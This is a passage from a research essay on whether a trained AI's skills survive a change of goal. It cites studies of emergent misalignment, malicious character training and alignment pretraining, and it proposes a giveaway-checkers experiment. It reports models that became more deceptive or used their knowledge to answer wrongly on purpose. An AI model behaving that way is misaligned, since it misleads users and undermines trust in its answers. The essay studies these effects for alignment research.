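| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

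Four of the models behaved considerably worse while their ability changed by less than two points. Ministral-3-14B's behaviour changed most and it lost the most ability, but Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much with a far smaller shift in behaviour. The loss of ability therefore does not simply follow the change in behaviour.

The fall in coherence counts more strongly against the view that competence survives. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B did slightly better on the ability tests but gave far fewer coherent replies. Domingues and colleagues think this is a side effect of fine-tuning, and *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) provides some support. It tested 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden rules, such as rules about whether to buy a car. These models averaged 85.7% of the original model's conversation score. Wang and colleagues then trained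 new copies on the same rules with a different method, which teaches a model to prefer one answer to another, and the new copies conversed significantly better. Since the rules were the same, at least part of the damage must have come from the training method.

The order in which skill and behaviour change also suggests that one can change without the other. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and saw consistent emergent misalignment in only two. In the runs where misalignment appeared, the last copy saved before it became measurable had already learned 93% of the coding task on average. A model can therefore have nearly all of the trained skill with or without the broader change in behaviour, although a slight change might have started before the tests could detect it.

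All of these models had acquired their abilities before anyone changed their behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied what models learned about AI from the beginning. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on ordinary web text, and for some they added a small share (about 1%) of artificial documents about AI systems that behaved well or badly. They asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action in invented situations. The model trained on ordinary text alone chose the bad action 45% of the time. Documents about badly behaved AI raised this to 51%, and documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. The training that produced better behaviour reduced average ability by at most four percentage points.

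This is a small example of what the retraining claim requires, since one training method produced models with similar ability but different tendencies. However, the tendencies differed less than the scores suggest. On questions for which the researchers had written no artificial documents, the documents about bad behaviour had no effect, while those about good behaviour lowered the rate from 40% to 6%.

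### What the ability scores measure

An ability test can mislead if the model's new goal affects how it answers. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to adopt various characters. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.4% before this training, 65.3% with a loving character and 53.9% with a malicious one. But the malicious character's description encourages it to give plausible advice that misleads people, so the lower score could mean that the model had lost knowledge or that it was using its knowledge to answer wrongly.

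The other two models lost much less. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 74.1% originally and 73.5% with the malicious character, so becoming malicious does not always lower the score. Researchers could investigate Llama's drop with a task in which acting maliciously requires knowledge, such as picking the wrong answer that would harm a user most. A model that had lost its knowledge of the subject would do badly at this task too.

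An unchanged score does not prove that the model is good at its new goal. Domingues and colleagues' models could still do arithmetic after fine-tuning, which shows that they had kept an old skill. The benchmark measures how often they deceive people but not how well they do it. A model that lies more often may still be a poor liar, and the constructive argument requires an agent competent at the goal it has acquired.

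### Goals that are plausible in human writing

These experiments fit a commenter's suggestion on *Orthogonality is expensive* that foundation models can pursue any goal that is plausible given their training data. Human writing is full of liars, saboteurs and villainous machines, so a model that becomes malicious can draw on many examples. Tice and colleagues' results also fit this suggestion, because changing the descriptions of AI in the training text changed how the models behaved.

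If the commenter is right, these models have the same limitation as the CoinRun agent, though their range of goals is much wider. Their training data already contained the new goals, along with examples of people pursuing them. Successful changes between such goals cannot show that competence would survive a change to a goal outside that range.

It is not obvious which goals fall outside the range a trained model can adopt. Almost any goal becomes a little plausible once somebody has written it down, and Bostrom's example of counting sand on Boracay now appears in many discussions of AI. But a text can mention a goal without showing how to achieve it. A model may have read about the sand counter many times without ever reading a competent plan for counting the sand. The suggestion that training text limits a model's goals is therefore more convincing about which goals the model can adopt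 than about how well it can pursue them.

The number game is some evidence that competence can extend further. Rada and Lisý chose versions that were unlikely to appear in training data, and most of the models still played them well, partly because the new aim had a familiar structure. The more a goal differs from anything in the data, the more a model will have to work out for itself.

The commenter expects the suggestion to be most accurate for models that have not had further reinforcement learning based on results, and guesses that some of the flexibility would survive such training. The fine-tuning experiments here cannot test that guess because their models learned from examples to imitate or pairs of answers to compare. A model trained for a long time to win games or complete tasks might become more like the specialised policies in the robot experiments.

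### Following an instruction and having a goal

A language model that plays the number game well shows that it can use its skills for an aim it is given, but winning need not be its final goal. Fine-tuning provides somewhat better evidence, because the changed behaviour appears when nobody asks for it. Maiya and colleagues also found that characters instilled by training lasted better than characters described in a prompt. When told to drop any role-play, models with prompted characters often went back to acting as the usual helpful assistant.

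Behaviour can be durable without amounting to a goal. Armstrong's rough test for a goal is whether an agent achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions, but most tests of emergent misalignment use single replies. Domingues and colleagues also found that the changes varied in kind, even between fine-tuned models with the same overall rate of misaligned answers on a standard set of eight questions. In 68% of the matched pairs they compared, the size of the shift in at least one kind of bad behaviour differed by more than 0.20. For example, one model might have become much more deceptive and the other more inclined to discriminate.

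This looks more like a set of altered habits than a change of final goal. Brown and Young's maze agents are closer to having goals, because they made consistent choices and travelled to what they chose, but they were much less capable. None of these experiments combines a highly capable agent, a clear change of final goal and a measurement of skill at the new goal.

### An experiment that would decide the question

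Researchers could combine an agent's existing competence with a new goal by changing its goal without letting it practise the new one. Checkers is a convenient example because it has a reversed version, giveaway checkers, in which a player wins by losing all their pieces. The board and the legal moves are the same, but a good move in one game is often bad in the other.

The researchers would first train an agent to play ordinary checkers well, without showing it any giveaway games. They would then train it on positions one move from the end, rewarding it for giving away its last piece. This would teach it the new goal but very little about how to achieve it. To check that it had acquired the goal and was not just following an instruction, they would put it in unfamiliar positions without instructions and see whether it kept trying to lose its pieces.

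Next, they would measure its skill over full games of giveaway checkers. They would need to compare it with an untrained agent and with a specialist that had practised giveaway checkers from the start. The share of competence that survived would be

K = (converted agent's score − untrained agent's score) / (specialist's score − untrained agent's score).

If the untrained agent won 5% of games against a standard opponent, the specialist 85% and the converted agent 65%, K would be (65 − 5)/(85 − 5), or 0.75. As a control, a second copy of the original agent should receive the same amount of extra training on the last moves of ordinary checkers. If that copy then played ordinary checkers much worse than before, the extra training itself would have harmed its play, and a low K would be weak evidence that skill depends on the goal.

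The researchers should also vary how long the agent can think. If K were 0.1 for instant moves and 0.8 with a minute of search, the agent would have kept its knowledge of the game and lost only its stored answers. If K stayed near zero however long the agent searched, its competence would depend more deeply on the goal of winning. A language model would need to be tested on an invented game, since it has probably read about giveaway checkers.

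The most informative version would repeat the experiment with agents of increasing skill. If K fell steadily as the original agents got better at ordinary checkers, that would mean greater competence was making goals harder to replace. If K stayed high, even in games and tasks much richer than checkers, that would give the constructive argument an example of a trained agent whose skill survived the change of goal.
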